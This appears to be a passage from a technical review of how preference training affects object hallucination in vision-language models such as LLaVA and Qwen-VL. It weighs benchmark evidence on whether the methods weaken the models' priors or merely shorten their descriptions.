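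OPA-DPO nearly halved the wrong answers about expected objects but did not change their advantage. It also increased the share of present objects that the model missed from 5% to 14%. Only HalluVL-DPO noticeably reduced the advantage, and most of it remained. In Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the advantage stayed at 1.6 after both SENTINEL and HalluVL-DPO.

On existence questions, these methods mostly seem to have moved the threshold for saying "yes". But annotators and detectors are more likely to overlook an expected object than an unrelated one. Some answers about expected objects may therefore be correct even though they are scored as wrong, and we should not expect any training to remove them.

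In the same tests, however, SENTINEL reduced the share of LLaVA's descriptions that contained a false object from 53.0% to 9.0%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it reduced that share from 28.6% to 23.6%, while accuracy on objects that were expected but absent stayed at 81%.

The Antidote result shows that an improvement can be limited to one form of question. The model learned to reject false premises, yet when asked directly, it became slightly more likely to confirm an object that was expected in the scene but absent. When Khayatan and colleagues left one type of training pair out of HalluVL-DPO, performance fell mainly on tests with the same type of question. Leaving out pairs that contrasted right and wrong attributes of visible objects, however, lowered scores on every test.

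*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, November 2026) found a similar divide. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 8,386 preference pairs in four ways, including plain DPO and versions that account for the severity of errors. The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 53.0% to between 36.0% and 40.3%. On POPE's adversarial questions, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.18 before this training and 83.87 to 83.91 in the three trained versions with usable results.

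That difference is too small to show that training made the answers worse. Plain DPO reduced wrong "yes" answers from about 8.9% to 8.1% of the absent objects and correct "yes" answers from 79.1% to 78.1% of the present objects, so the gain and the loss were about equal. But the model gave so few wrong "yes" answers before training that POPE left little room for improvement, so the result doesn't rule out that training weakened the prior's effect in harder scenes.

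### Whether trained models merely say less

A model can avoid false objects by naming fewer objects of any kind. AMBER, the benchmark with detailed object labels, measures this as coverage, the share of the labelled objects in a picture that the description mentions. Wang and colleagues reported coverage for both of the models they trained with mDPO:

| Model and training | Objects covered | Descriptions with a hallucination |
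|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, none | 75.6% | 64.9% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 74.1% | 58.9% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 67.4% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 51.8% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 55.1% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 52.4% | 24.5% |

Bunny lost 11% of its coverage, which Wang and colleagues consider minor compared with the fall in hallucinations. LLaVA lost no coverage, so naming fewer real objects cannot explain its improvement. Leaving out objects might explain some of Bunny's improvement, because false objects tend to come late in a description. A model that omits late objects will lose more false ones than real ones without recognizing objects any more accurately.

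Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less*, measured how much this matters for four trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used RLAIF-V, HA-DPO, CHAIR-DPO (which rewards a low CHAIR score) and CSR (in which the model helps to score its own responses). Lee took the untrained model and raised the score of the token that ends a description, so that it stopped earlier. The increase was just enough for the model to mention the same share of real objects as a trained one. The remaining difference in false objects can't then come from lower coverage alone. The share of the gain that early stopping reproduces is

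$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{untrained rate}-\text{rate with early stopping}}{\text{untrained rate}-\text{trained rate}}$$

For RLAIF-V, 14.4% of object mentions were false before training and 3.4% after. Stopping the untrained model early lowered its rate to about 7.6%, which reproduced 61% of the gain from training. Across two sets of 500 MSCOCO photographs, early stopping reproduced 58% to 61% of the gain for RLAIF-V, 61% to 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% to 86% for CSR. HA-DPO's original gain was too small to estimate this share reliably.

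On AMBER, stopping LLaVA's descriptions early, without preference training, reduced its coverage by 10% and its share of false mentions by 38%. In Bunny, mDPO reduced coverage by 11% and halved the share of false mentions, from 9.8% to 4.9%. If Bunny behaves like LLaVA, lower coverage could account for most of its improvement.

Controlling for length would not have revealed this. The RLAIF-V model wrote slightly longer descriptions than the untrained one (93 words against 90) but named fewer kinds of object (2.2 against 3.2). When Lee matched the untrained model to the trained ones on word count instead of coverage, it reproduced at most 22% of the gain for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR.

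When Lee made these three trained models write more, the longer descriptions recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost object coverage on MSCOCO, and about 95% of the extra object mentions repeated something already named. This suggests that the models had become less likely to name certain objects at all, and had not simply learned to stop earlier. The objects they left out were mostly ones the untrained model mentioned late. They dropped 3% to 7% of the real objects in the first third of the untrained model's list and 36% to 51% of those in the last third.

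If training made a model 36% to 51% less likely to mention the masked object, as with real objects that come late, the 7B rate on masked scenes would fall from 68.6% to between 34% and 44%, a range that includes SENTINEL's 38.8%. Lee did not test SENTINEL, so it may omit fewer real objects. But without its scores on the matched photographs, its gain on masked scenes doesn't show that it identifies their contents more accurately.

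But saying less explains only part of the drop in false mentions. At equal coverage, the RLAIF-V model's share of false mentions was 4.3 to 5.0 points lower than the untrained model's. For CHAIR-DPO the difference was 2.4 to 4.6 points, and for CSR 1.3 to 2.5.

On existence questions, the rate of "yes" answers left less of the trained models' accuracy unexplained. Lee reproduced each trained model's POPE accuracy to within 0.8 points by shifting the untrained model's log-odds of "yes" until it answered "yes" as often as the trained model. This agrees with Khayatan and colleagues' results, in which the advantage of expected objects did not change.

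### Answers without a picture

If training changes the prior itself, a model's answers without a picture should change too. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen3-VL-8B on ViSiP-Bench, where every correct answer is unusual. A correct answer without the picture therefore means the model did not choose the usual one.

Of the three methods, only NaPO (noise-aware preference optimization) is preference training. It teaches the model to prefer answers based on the picture over answers that follow the prior. Post-hoc, which Ma and colleagues also class as a training method, uses the model's probabilities for an empty image to penalize answers driven by the prior. Their own method, MAPS (model-aware prior softening), is ordinary fine-tuning on text.

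| Training | Correct without a picture, of 4,500 | Repeats its wrong blank answer | Correct with the picture | Errors that repeat the blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 42.7% | 51.3% | 88% |
| Post-hoc | 385 | 32.1% | 61.9% | 84% |
| NaPO | 209 | 37.1% | 57.3% | 87% |
| MAPS | 154 | 35.1% | 59.0% | 86% |

Ma and colleagues describe Post-hoc as making the model's prior answers collapse towards random. The number of correct answers more than doubled, from 147 to 385, but random guessing would give 1,125. The same increase would occur if the model guessed on about a quarter of the questions and answered the rest as before. NaPO's increase would correspond to guessing on about 6% of the questions.

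NaPO therefore changed the model's expectations a little, but that explains only a small part of its effect. It added 62 correct answers without the picture and about 230 with it, not counting questions the model could already answer blind. The remaining errors are also of the same kind as before, since 87% still repeat the blank answer. VCD, which changes decoding but not the model's weights, lowered prior adherence to 39.2%, 2 points above NaPO's level, so a drop of about this size is possible without changing the prior.

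The count of correct blank answers is a coarse measure of the prior. If training lowers the probability of "yellow" for a banana from 99% to 60%, the blank answer is still "yellow" and the count stays the same. Blank answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) asked untrained models the yes/no questions from CDH-Bench without the pictures, using several wordings. Qwen3-VL-32B consistently favoured the usual state in 57% of cases with one wording and 24% with another. For LLaVA-1.6-34B, the figure ranged from 47% to zero. A before-and-after comparison would need several wordings to show that the prior had changed.

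### Teaching a model that exceptions exist

MAPS is based on the idea that penalizing the usual answer damages useful knowledge, so it leaves that knowledge in place and adds facts about exceptions. For each common expectation, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a question with ten possible answers, and the model being trained answers it without a picture. If the model gives any option a probability above 90%, Claude writes 20 sentences about rare but real exceptions. If the expectation is that swans are white, one sentence might describe a black swan. The model then trains on these sentences as plain text.

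As intended, prior adherence fell by 7.6 points, while the number of correct blank answers rose only from 147 to 154. In six other models with the same settings, adherence fell by 3.4 to 8.1 points and correct blank answers rose by 2 to 7. Unlike Post-hoc and NaPO, MAPS caused little loss of general ability.

It is less certain that MAPS softens the prior, as its name implies. The average visual information gain, which measures how far the picture moves the log-odds of the correct answer, rose from 10.6 to 18.8. In the log-odds formula, that looks like stronger evidence rather than a weaker prior. The rise could also mean that the model became more confident in general, because doubling every log-odds value would double the gain without changing any answers. But accuracy also rose, so some answers did improve.

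The median gain also limits how much the prior can have weakened. The small constant in the formula keeps each log-odds value between about −16.1 and +16.1. After MAPS, the gain was 18.9 or more for at least half of the questions. For those questions, the log-odds without the picture must have been at or below 16.1 − 18.9 = −2.8, so the model still gave the correct, unusual answer a probability of less than 6% when it had no picture.

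Lowering the threshold for selecting expectations from 90% to 50% reduced adherence further, to 33.1%, but it also raised the count of correct blank answers to 218 and lowered general scores. Targeting more expectations seems to bring back some of the damage that MAPS should avoid.

MAPS shows that a model's answers can match unusual pictures more often while its blank answers stay nearly the same, which the definition of removal allows. But ViSiP-Bench has no ordinary versions of its scenes, so it can't rule out that the model has learned to give unusual answers whenever it gets a picture. The stable scores on general benchmarks make a strong effect of this kind unlikely.

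### The missing internal measurements

Nobody seems to have published probe or patching results for the same altered scenes before and after preference training.

The nearest substitute is Lee's comparison of word probabilities, which measures how much more or less probable each object word becomes under a trained model, using captions that the untrained LLaVA wrote for 500 ordinary photographs. Of the four trained versions in the main study, only RLAIF-V showed a large image-dependent preference for real objects over false ones. It also kept the largest gain at equal coverage, so its training probably improved its use of the image to some extent. But the test includes no scenes with an expected object removed, and it measures the model's output rather than the steps that produce it. It therefore can't show whether the model now gives more weight to the sight of a bare worktop or less to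 the fact that the room is a kitchen.
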